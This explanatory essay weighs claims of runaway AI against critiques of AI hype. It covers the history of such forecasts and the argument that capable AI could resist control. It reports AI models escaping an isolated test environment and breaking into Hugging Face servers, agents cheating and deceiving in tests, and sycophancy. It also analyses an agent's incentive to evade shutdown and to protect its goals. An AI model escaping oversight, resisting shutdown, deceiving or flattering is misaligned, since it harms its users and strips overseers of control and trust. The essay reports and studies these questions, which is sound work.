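# Claims of runaway AI and the "emperor has no clothes" critique of AI hype

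## What is being claimed, and what does "the emperor has no clothes" mean here?

Runaway AI is artificial intelligence that improves itself, or acts, beyond the point where people can correct or stop it. Some researchers, company executives and politicians say such systems are possible and may be near. Critics reply that this is hype, and some of them cite the fairy tale about the emperor who had no clothes. The two sides interpreted the same event in opposite ways in July 2026, when OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took the break-in as a "warning shot" against making the models any smarter.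 John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in the same report that OpenAI has always told a story about how dangerous its models are, and that investors read it as a story about how powerful they are.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, so people who agree about every fact may still disagree about whether AGI has arrived or is a long way off, depending on whether they test only for fluent conversation or also for competence in the physical world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which appears in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), covers any machine that far outdoes people at mental work in "virtually all domains of interest". The route usually proposed from AGI to superintelligence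 is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it.

A system is misaligned if it pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend, even if it is neither malicious nor conscious. Brookings, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a program trained to collect points in a computer racing game because its developers assumed that points would lead it to win. It learned to go round in circles collecting points and did not win the race. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions as well as produce text. A misaligned agent acts on its unintended aims, which is why misalignment and agents are so often discussed together. Runaway AI is AI that people cannot control, so the term would cover an agent of middling ability that nobody could shut off but not a superintelligent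 system that reliably stopped on request.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, fraud, sexual deepfakes and harm to vulnerable users. People also disagree about these terms. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that some researchers call a risk "existential" when it threatens the existence of particular people or communities. They also object to calling present harms "near term", since bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future and the phrase can make people who work on them sound short-sighted. Using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that discrimination by police software is not a safety issue for the people it affects.

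### The tale and its logic

In Andersen's *The Emperor's New Clothes* (1837), two swindlers offer to weave a cloth that is invisible to anyone who is stupid or unfit for his office. They set up empty looms and keep the silk and gold they are given. The emperor sends an old minister to look, then another official, and then goes himself. Each sees nothing, fears that he is unfit, and praises the pattern. The emperor parades through the city, and the crowd admires his clothes until a small child says that he has nothing on. The whisper spreads until all the people are shouting it. The emperor senses that they are right but finishes the procession anyway, while his chamberlains pretend to carry his train.

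Everyone in the story can see from the start that the emperor is naked. They keep quiet because they fear the penalty for speaking, and because each hears the others' praise and wrongly concludes that they can see the cloth. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. In *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge*, the psychologist Steven Pinker explains what changes when the child speaks. The child tells the onlookers nothing new about the emperor, but he speaks where all can hear, so each of them now knows that the others know. This common knowledge turns their deference into ridicule.

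Saying this of AI therefore means that AI can do none of what its sellers claim, or much less, that the people who marvel at it have doubts but keep quiet for fear of looking stupid or behind the times, and that somebody is profiting from the deception.

The part of the tale about silence doesn't fit AI well, because people in the field have expressed doubts publicly for years. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body, reported that 76% of the 475 AI researchers it surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, a result that Brookings cites. Critics also publish under their own names in well-known outlets. Some people, perhaps in companies or investment firms, may still praise what they privately doubt, but showing this would require comparing what they say in public with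 what they say in confidence.

Anyone in the street could see that the emperor was naked, but finding out whether a model can carry out a break-in unaided takes access and testing, and the company that built the model usually has the most access. Andersen also tells his readers early on that the looms are empty, whereas in the dispute over AI that is the open question. Anyone who uses the image has therefore stated a conclusion and still needs to provide evidence for it.

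Researchers who fear runaway AI can claim the role of the child in the tale, just as skeptics can, because on their account officials are ignoring an obvious danger. Brookings said in 2025 that policymakers tended to dismiss existential risk as overblown and speculative, and ABC News described the Hugging Face disclosure as a "told-you-so moment" for people who had warned of such risks for years. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the so-called godfathers of AI, wrote after the break-in that controlled tests had for months shown agents willing to cheat and deceive. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, he calls the event a real-world case that should serve as a wake-up call. In these researchers' version of the tale, the missing clothes are control over AI, because companies describe their safeguards and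 officials admire them, but nobody has a method for making sure that a very capable system keeps to what people want. The "highly isolated" testing environment that OpenAI's models got out of is an example of such a safeguard.

### Three versions of the critique

Critics who say "the emperor has no clothes" about warnings of runaway AI may be making one or more of three claims. The first is that the systems cannot do what the warnings assume and will not be able to soon. The second is that the warnings serve the people who issue them, by impressing investors, attracting staff or shaping regulation. The third is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms.

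Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose a laboratory announces that its new model can break into bank networks.

- The model cannot in fact do it. The staff sincerely believe that it can, and they lose customers by saying so. Regulators go on pursuing ordinary fraud as before. Here the critic is right about abilities and wrong about motives and attention.
- The model can do it, and the laboratory times the announcement to help it raise money. Regulators again carry on as before. Here the critic is right only about motives.
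- The model can do it, and the announcement costs the laboratory money. But a parliamentary committee drops its inquiry into sexual deepfakes to hold one on bank networks. Here the critic is right only about attention.

Some people who reacted to the Hugging Face break-in separate the claims in this way. Thickstun, for example, criticizes OpenAI's motives but largely accepts the claim about abilities. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, he describes OpenAI's disclosure as part of a messaging campaign that he traces back to 2019, when the company announced GPT-2. He says the campaign's explicit message is that the technology is dangerous, and its implicit message is that the technology deserves large investments and privileged regulatory status. In the same interview, he grants that language models are getting quite good at finding security holes and will keep improving, but he is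 unworried because defenders can use the same skill to close the holes.

Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, suggests that OpenAI benefits from the warning and that the danger is real. He told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the announcement was "very obviously" public relations first and an admission of fault second. He also said the real story was OpenAI's recklessness, because it had reduced the guardrails, run the models in badly sealed environments and failed to watch them closely enough to shut them down.

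The claims about abilities, motives and attention are separate, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Testing the systems provides evidence about their abilities. Judging motives requires knowing who gains from a warning and whether people with nothing to gain say the same. The claim about attention requires measurements of news coverage, funding or legislation over time. Evidence for one claim does not establish another. If a company gains from a claim, that is a good reason to check it, but it does not make the claim false, and those who dismiss the claim can have interests too. Brookings, which advised policymakers to spend most of their effort on risks other than extinction, discloses that Meta is one of its donors and states that no donation influenced its conclusions. Pointing to the donor would be a poor answer to its argument. The charge of criti-hype (criticism that repeats a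 technology's inflated claims in order to warn about them) also depends on what the systems can do, because the charge fails if the claims are accurate.

### Two writers who use the image

Amar Bhidé, a professor of health policy at Columbia University who has written on innovation, questions AI's claimed abilities. His op-ed appeared on his own site as *The New Emperor's Old Clothes* and on Project Syndicate as "The Boring Truth About AI". In his version of the tale, the emperor is wearing clothes that people have seen before. Bhidé argues that transformative technologies, from steam engines to vaccines, develop slowly as many people discover and overcome unforeseen problems, and that laws, courts and police adapt along the way. He considers nuclear weapons a misleading comparison because the Manhattan Project was an exception with an urgent military mandate, whereas AI developers have worked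 for more than seven decades with halting results. IBM's chess computer beat Garry Kasparov 40 years after an IBM researcher wrote the company's first chess program, and its successor, Watson, won $1 million on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but then failed commercially.

Bhidé also argues on technical grounds that machine learning needs reliable feedback, meaning unambiguous outcomes from a stable process, and that human intentions are neither unambiguous nor stable. He thinks this limit also applies to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. When he tried using them for a book he was writing, checking their fabrications took more time than the models saved. He concludes that they warrant neither euphoria nor panic, though he allows that a breakthrough may come someday.

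The parts of this case vary in strength. The book trial is one man's experience with chatbots, starting in December 2022, and is weak evidence about later systems. The historical pattern is broader, but Bhidé's own exception shows that concentrated money and urgency can speed up a technology, so the argument depends on AI lacking them. The point about feedback seems the most durable, but it may apply least to AI research, where recursive self-improvement would have to begin. AI research is largely programming, and programming and mathematics often supply unambiguous outcomes, since a program either passes its tests or fails them.

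Nolan Higdon wrote "The Emperor Has No Artificial Intelligence" in May 2026, and the essay also appeared as *Gen Z Calls Out the Big Tech Hype* (2026). He criticises boosters, the critics' name for people who believe AI will soon be immensely powerful and mostly good. He begins with students booing speakers who praised AI at that month's graduation ceremonies, then turns to the investor Marc Andreessen, who had claimed on Joe Rogan's podcast that the industry had reached AGI. According to Higdon, Andreessen argued that the systems respond like a human when prompted and that industry is adopting them rapidly. Higdon replies that seeming intelligent to people is different from being intelligent, and that industry has rushed into bad bets before, citing the crashes of 1929 and 2008. He adds that language models recognise patterns in text, and that scholars do not yet agree on what human intelligence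 is.

These are fair answers to Andreessen, since neither a humanlike manner nor fast adoption proves AGI. They are much weaker against a warning about runaway AI, because a program can break into a server whether or not we call it intelligent. Higdon himself calls today's AI "incredibly impressive", and he blames it for giving dangerous medical advice, helping people make child sexual abuse material and, in his account, leading children to suicide through chatbots. If he is right, "no clothes" in his essay has to mean that the systems lack a humanlike mind, not that they lack effects.

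### Who holds which view

Public debate tends to sort all these people into two camps. Bristow and colleagues, writing after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training had set researchers against one another, label the stereotypes Ethics and Alignment. In caricature, the Ethics camp cares about bias, inequality and mistreated workers, sees the causes as social, and rejects AI hype. The Alignment camp cares about extinction, sees a technical problem of getting a powerful system to do what people want, and thinks the hype is justified. Behind the stereotypes is a real disagreement. People near the Alignment pole think developers will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while people near the Ethics pole think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Those near the Alignment pole also tend to count everyone's interests, including those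 of future generations, while those near the Ethics pole tend to put first the people who already bear most of the burdens.

Two camps are too few to describe the debate, though, because people also disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether companies gain from talk of extinction, whether it is dangerous to release powerful models openly, and whether the concentration of power in a few firms threatens democracy. A person in either camp can hold almost any combination of views on these questions, and the political left and right both contain people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't. Bristow and colleagues list further groups that neither stereotype describes, including security professionals, open-source developers, regulators, venture capitalists and the accelerationists who call themselves "e/acc". They also find that both camps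 support many of the same policies and think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously.

The paper uses examples and citations to show that mixed positions exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. Measuring that requires a survey that asks about each belief separately. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports such a survey. AI experts rated separate statements from 1 to 5, including one that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and the study examined which answers went together.

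Four positions recur in the dispute over runaway AI. Alarmed researchers such as Soares and Bengio hold that developers cannot yet guarantee what a highly capable system will aim at, and that the problem gets worse as systems become more capable. They need not believe that today's models could end civilisation. Boosters such as Andreessen share their high estimate of the technology's power but expect mostly good results. Skeptics of capability, such as Bhidé, doubt the speed and reach of progress, though many of them find AI useful. Critics focused on present harms hold that the people AI is already hurting should get attention first. Their case does not depend on how capable AI is, since both crude and sophisticated hiring programs can discriminate.

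Many people hold more than one of these views, or a view that combines parts of several. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, answered Bengio that calling an agent reckless is a category error. The Indian Express reports that she treats a system's deceptive behaviour as evidence about the developer's testing and safeguards, and that she calls for testing duties, incident reports and liability. She does not dismiss the break-in, and she thinks technical fixes need legal enforcement alongside them. Brookings accepts that building superintelligence would be extremely risky until researchers make progress on misalignment, but it still puts present harms first because it considers such systems remote. The rest of its position depends on that estimate, which dates from July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face break-in.

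## How old are these alarms and dismissals, and how have they fared?

Long before anyone had built an electronic computer, people were warning that machines would take over. By 1960 a mathematician and an engineer had debated this in the journal *Science*, and much of what they wrote would fit into this year's debate.

### Butler and Turing

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, the writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would succeed humanity as rulers of the earth. He compared the lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and observed that machines had developed far faster than any plant or animal. He thought people were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would in time do for machines what intellect had done for the human race. People would then be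 to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed and repair them.

It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. He imagines a "fertile union between two steam engines" and ends by calling for the destruction of every machine on earth. But two of his points have lasted: that machinery already helped to make machinery, and that if people found it impossible to give machines up, they had already lost control. He thought the outcome was only a matter of time but set no date, so the passing of time cannot prove him wrong.

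The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the idea a more technical form in a talk on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) disputed the common claim that nobody can make a machine think for them, and sketched how a machine might learn from experience. Turing also argued briefly that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler reworked his letter. Turing did not explain why superior thinking should lead to control. I. J. Good, a wartime colleague, supplied part of the missing argument in 1965, when he described machines that design better machines.

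A year before the broadcast, Turing (1950) made a testable forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person in typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. No program had managed this by 2000.

### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular reassurance that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it and so must always remain under its maker's control.

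He began with programs that play games. The simplest kind gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games periodically and changes the weights to those that would have best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play, a checkers program of this kind could beat its programmer, who had written the learning procedure but could no longer follow many of the steps that led to a move.

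Wiener's second point was that people can correct a machine only if they know what it is doing while there is still time to act. A machine can therefore escape correction just by being faster than its operators, even if it is no cleverer, and "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His third point was that machines take instructions literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games could win on points and destroy the country it was meant to defend, if the scoring rules differed from what the country wanted. He concluded that people who start a process they can't interrupt had better give it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

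He also made a comparison with slavery. Owners want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience. This is the weakest of his arguments when applied to machines, because slaves already have interests of their own. His points about speed and literalness do not depend on machines having interests, and together they describe runaway AI in the sense used here.

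Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its main argument. Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who believes otherwise, he wrote, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

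*Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature in *Fortune* (Burck, 1964), gives a fuller version of Samuel's position. He expected programs to modify their own rules and machines to design more powerful machines. But he insisted that a machine could do neither until a person had shown it how, and that a person who understood enough to do so would stay in charge. His checkers program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, and used no technique beyond human understanding.

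Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than it seems. Wiener's warning did not depend on machines having a will. The only aim in his bottle factory example is the owner's, and the harm comes from the owner stating it badly and noticing the problem too late. Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" fairly describes what Yoshua Bengio fears today, that a system will work out subgoals, such as surviving, from whatever goal its developers set. Brookings made both men's points in 2025, saying that AI models are tools that do what people tell them and that people may tell them the wrong thing.

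Samuel had a better case when he claimed that a machine can do only what somebody understands well enough to teach it. If that is true, control should grow along with ability. His own program did not quite fit the claim, since it adjusted its own weights, though only for factors he had chosen. Today's language models fit it much less well, because developers train them on examples and do not write down the rules by which they answer.

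Samuel allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck supported him by estimating that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. His arithmetic is wrong, because at those prices the article's own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each give about $10.5 billion, roughly a hundred-millionth of his estimate.

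Robert Fano offered a different reassurance in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine feature that also included an interview with Wiener. He said that a computer, like a knife, may be a dangerous weapon in irresponsible hands, but nobody would think of banning knives. His comparison addresses misuse but not Wiener's example of a responsible factory owner who gives a bad instruction.

Even then, IBM stood to gain both from reassuring the public that computers were harmless and from impressing investors. According to the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, when Samuel was about to demonstrate his first checkers program, IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson Sr., predicted that the demonstration would raise the company's stock by 15 points, and it did.

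Two decades later Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged that Wiener's fears had been "largely unjustified". He also pointed out that Wiener had made the opposite mistake in 1952, thinking computers too limited to be dangerous and incapable of information processing. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* argues that Wiener's and Butler's prophecies did not come true, and that today's alarmists are again insisting that this time is different.

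That is fair to Wiener's warnings about employment. In 1949 he predicted factories almost without workers and an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty", but by 1981 the automatic factory he envisaged still did not fully exist. It is less fair to the 1960 article, which mostly makes a conditional claim that if people start a fast machine they can't interrupt and give it the wrong aim, the results will be bad. For decades most computer programs were too narrow to test this claim much.

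### The deflating tradition

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized people who promised intelligent machines. He found that game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had all shown dramatic early success, then run into unexpected difficulty. In translation, five American government agencies had spent about $16 million over ten years without getting a system that translated well.

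His best arguments were about chess. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. The program he wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw played legal but poor chess, and in October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Meanwhile, its reputation grew. Wiener told a philosophers' meeting in 1959 that machines could answer a master's moves with the textbook replies until some point in the middle game. Wiener, the most prominent alarmist of the day, had accepted the builders' inflated account of their product. Critics now call this criti-hype. The error doesn't undermine Wiener's argument, because his argument rested on checkers, where a program did beat its author.

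Dreyfus made a similar mistake. He reported that Samuel's program had beaten a former Connecticut checkers champion, which is how IBM described the player, Robert Nealey. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* explains that Nealey first won the state title four years after the game.

In the philosophical part of the paper, Dreyfus argued that digital computers cannot judge relevance as people do. Someone betting on a horse looks at its age, jockey and past results, but occasionally the deciding fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine could never finish checking every such fact, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the one that mattered. Dreyfus thought people cope by keeping such possibilities at the edge of awareness, sensing what is essential, and leaving meanings vague until a decision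 requires precision. He believed digital computers could do none of these things, so he called ordinary translation and the recognition of varied or distorted patterns intractable for them, and expected only limited progress in chess and go.

Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, saying that he was not debating the conclusions but objecting to "muddled thinking". Dreyfus has proved more right about the programs of his day than about computers in general. No computer had become chess champion by Simon's deadline, but digital computers now translate, recognise faces and play go, the last better than any person. These systems mostly learn from examples, which is how Dreyfus said people acquire such skills, so his attack on hand-written rules holds up, but he was wrong to think that a digital machine could not work any other way.

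The mathematician James Lighthill reached a similar verdict in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. He found that no part of the field had produced the impact its founders had promised, and he blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search multiplies with every step. He thought well of industrial automation and computer models of the nervous system but criticized the attempt to join the two by building general-purpose robots. The Council then cut its support for AI, and only a few British universities kept sizeable groups. The cuts may have helped make his pessimism come true, though they can hardly explain what American programs had failed to do before 1973.

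Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was troubled by how people responded to his program ELIZA (1966). It found keywords in what a person typed and turned the person's own words into a question or a prompt, as a psychotherapist might. It had no model of what the words meant. Yet people confided in it, and his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that there are decisions people should not hand over to computers, even if computers become able to make them. His experience with ELIZA is good evidence that we can learn very little about a machine from feeling understood by it, but it was never evidence about what later machines would be able to do.

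### The warnings of 2014 and 2023

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) revived, on a larger scale, Wiener's example of a factory that follows its instructions literally. As Brookings retells the case, a superintelligent system told to make paper clips takes resources from everything else, foresees that people will try to stop it, and fights them because being stopped would defeat its goal. The resistance is new, since Wiener's machine outruns its owner but has no reason to oppose him. In the same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking, with the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, warned that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all".

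In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter proposing a policy response to these worries. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to check. Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, but the laboratories did not adopt the pause.

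Critics sometimes responded to a broader demand than the letter made. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, for example, described the letter as a call for an immediate halt to AI development. It mainly objected that there was little evidence of "nonhuman minds" in a chatbot, which it described as no more conscious than a phone's autocorrect. That is a stronger argument against the letter's rhetoric than against the pause itself.

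The most pointed reply to the pause letter came within days, from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The letter had cited their 2021 paper to support its case. That paper called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. The four argued that the harms of AI are present ones and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They saw the letter's talk of powerful digital minds as hype that drew attention away from exploited workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for synthetic media, and asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and label machine-made content. The letter did raise disinformation and lost jobs,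 as New Lines Magazine acknowledged, so the dispute was partly about emphasis and whom to hold responsible.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its own one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no date or probability and proposes no specific measures, which helps explain how people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it, but also means that nobody can check it as a forecast. An editorial in *Nature* that June took up the complaint that such talk is a distraction.

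### A short record of failed forecasts

The forecasts below come from works already mentioned. Dreyfus quotes those of Simon and the computer scientist Herbert Gelernter, Burck reports Samuel's, and Brookings quotes that of Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A computer passes for a person often enough in five minutes of typed conversation | About 2000 | Missed |
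| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Missed; a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | Missed |
| Gelernter, 1960 | Machines prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | Missed |
| Samuel, 1964 | Businessmen discuss problems with computers almost as with employees | About 1984 | Missed; fluent chatbots came nearly 40 years later |
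| Vinge, 1993 | The means exist to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Nobody had created it; whether the means existed is arguable |
| Wiener, 1952 | Information processing is beyond computers | No date | Wrong; by 1981 it was among their main uses |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Digital computers cannot translate ordinary language or recognise distorted patterns | No date | Wrong; they do both, with errors |
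| Dreyfus, 1965 | Chess and go yield to digital computers only to a small extent | No date | Wrong for chess by 1997 and for go by 2016 |

Some forecasts are too loose to include. Marvin Minsky of MIT said in 1964 that within thirty years computers would in many ways be smarter than people, but they were arguably already better at arithmetic. He also thought a machine that could hold a reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five with hard work, or might never come "if we loaf".

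The promises and dismissals are hard to compare because only the promises have dates. A promise has clearly failed if its date passes without the predicted event. A claim that something will never happen fails only when somebody builds it, and looks sound until then. A missed date also doesn't show that the event won't happen. The computer chess champion Simon predicted arrived thirty years late, when Kasparov lost the game that opens Distillations' *Thinking Machines*.

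Selection is a bigger problem, because people repeat forecasts that failed spectacularly and forget the ones that came true. Wiener mentions friends who expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years. According to a note in an annotated copy of his article, chess programs took roughly 23 years, which is within that range, yet hardly anybody quotes the friends. A few such omissions can change the estimated success rate a good deal. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next trial succeeds as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n trials. If all six dated promises in the table count as failures, the estimate is 1/8, or about 13%. Including the friends' forecast raises it to 2/9, or 22%, and four more forgotten successes would raise it to 6/13, or 46%. The rule also treats the forecasts as comparable trials, although they concern different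 tasks and methods. A fair success rate would need a list of forecasts written down before the outcomes were known. Even that would not be enough for warnings of extinction, because nobody would survive to record one that came true.

The reasons these predictions failed are more useful than the number that failed. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a machine translation researcher whom Dreyfus quotes, explained that early researchers had quickly solved many problems and thought they were nearly finished, when they had solved only the easiest ones. Anyone who extends a trend today could make the same mistake if the remaining tasks don't resemble those already done. Dreyfus, by contrast, mistook the limits of the methods of his time for limits of computers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that throughout the history of AI, people have been too optimistic and then found the work harder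 than they thought. The upper part of the table supports his view, but the lower part is a reason to be almost as wary of claims that computers will never do a particular task.

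## How could AI run away, and is it speeding up its own development?

People who fear runaway AI do not rely only on forecasts. They also have an argument about how it would happen, much of it older than any language model. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out before they turn to its critics. Condensed to four steps, it runs like this:

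1. People cannot state exactly what they want an AI system to do, so a system that pursues its stated goal will sometimes do harm.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, keeps its goal, gathers resources and becomes more capable. A capable system will therefore tend to seek these things, whatever its goal is.
3. AI systems that are good enough at AI research will build better systems, which will build better ones still, and their abilities may rise far above the human level in a short time.
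4. When people notice the harm and try to shut the system down or change its goal, it will resist, and it will be capable enough to succeed.

The third step matters most to the timing. Without it, people might still build systems with the wrong goals, but the systems would improve slowly and people would have years to study them.

### Goals, and reasons to protect them

The usual illustration of the first step is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. But language models don't take words as literally as the god who granted his wish, because they have learned what people usually mean from an enormous amount of human writing. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as that killing all humans is wrong. Mohamed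 El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that today's models err toward too much deference rather than a cold pursuit of goals. He points to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear.

But a system can know what people value without acting on it, much as a con man can. Training rewards whatever developers can measure, and sycophancy is one result. Developers wanted helpful answers but rewarded answers that people rated highly, and people often rate flattery highly. El Louadi's example therefore supports the first step more than it undermines it. But it doesn't support the leap from a flattering chatbot to a catastrophe, which depends on the argument's other steps.

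The second step is called the instrumental convergence thesis. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro published an early version in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*. It distinguishes final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which help it reach the final ones. A program that books flights and one that proves theorems have unrelated final goals, but neither will finish if somebody turns it off halfway. Self-preservation is therefore useful to both, and so are money, computing power and protection against having their goals rewritten.

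The weak point in the argument is the assumption that a system will seek whatever would be useful to it. A chess program would play better with more computing power, but it never tries to get any, because it can only make moves on the board. Instrumental convergence can affect a system's behaviour only if the system can foresee its own shutdown, can do something about it, and plans far enough ahead for the shutdown to matter.

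Even then, the incentive may be small. Suppose an agent will finish its task with probability *p* if left running, but people will switch it off first with probability *q*. Evading the switch raises its chance of success from *p*(1 − *q*) to *p*, a gain of *pq*. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, the gain is 0.09. If training has given the agent an aversion to evading people that outweighs this gain, it will let them switch it off.

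Defenders of the thesis can accept all of this. Companies are building agents that work for long periods with access to computers and the internet, so the three conditions are being met outside chess. Developers have to infer how averse an agent is to evading them from its behavior in tests, because they cannot measure it directly. On this reading, the thesis describes a pressure that training must outweigh, which is much easier to defend than a prediction that any intelligent machine will rebel.

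### Good's loop and its arithmetic

The third step comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

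Good's reasoning shows that each machine could improve on the one before. It doesn't show that the improvements would come faster and faster, because each might also be harder to find than the last. A simple equation separates the possibilities:

dI/dt = c × I^r

Here *I* is capability, *t* is time, and *c* sets the initial speed of growth. The exponent *r* sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Doubling capability multiplies the speed of growth by 2^r. If *r* is 0, there is no feedback, and capability rises by the same amount in every period. If *c* is 1 and capability starts at 1, the solution is I = e^t when *r* is 1, and I = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r)) for any other value of *r*.

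| r | Capability at t = 0.9 | Time taken by the first, second and third doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 |

When *r* is below 1, AI helps to improve AI, but each doubling of capability takes longer than the last. When *r* is exactly 1, the doublings come at a steady rate. Above 1 they come faster and faster, and when *r* is 2, capability becomes infinite at t = 1. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must stop holding before then, when electricity, chips or the time needed to run experiments becomes the limit. The equation can't be used to predict how far capability gets before that happens, which is the important question.

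The curves also look alike for a long time. At t = 0.5, capability is 1.5 with no feedback, about 1.6 with *r* at 0.5 or 1, and 2 with *r* at 2. Somebody with slightly noisy data from the first half of the run would struggle to tell which curve the data came from.

That is one reason why nobody has measured *r* well. Another is that capability has no natural unit. Suppose an index of test scores rises by 10 points every year. In index points there is no feedback, because the yearly gain does not depend on the level. But if every 10 points stand for a doubling of the useful work a model can do, the same record gives an *r* of 1. The companies have also been adding chips, money and staff while their models improved, so it is hard to isolate what the models contributed. And most of the data that would help is inside the companies.

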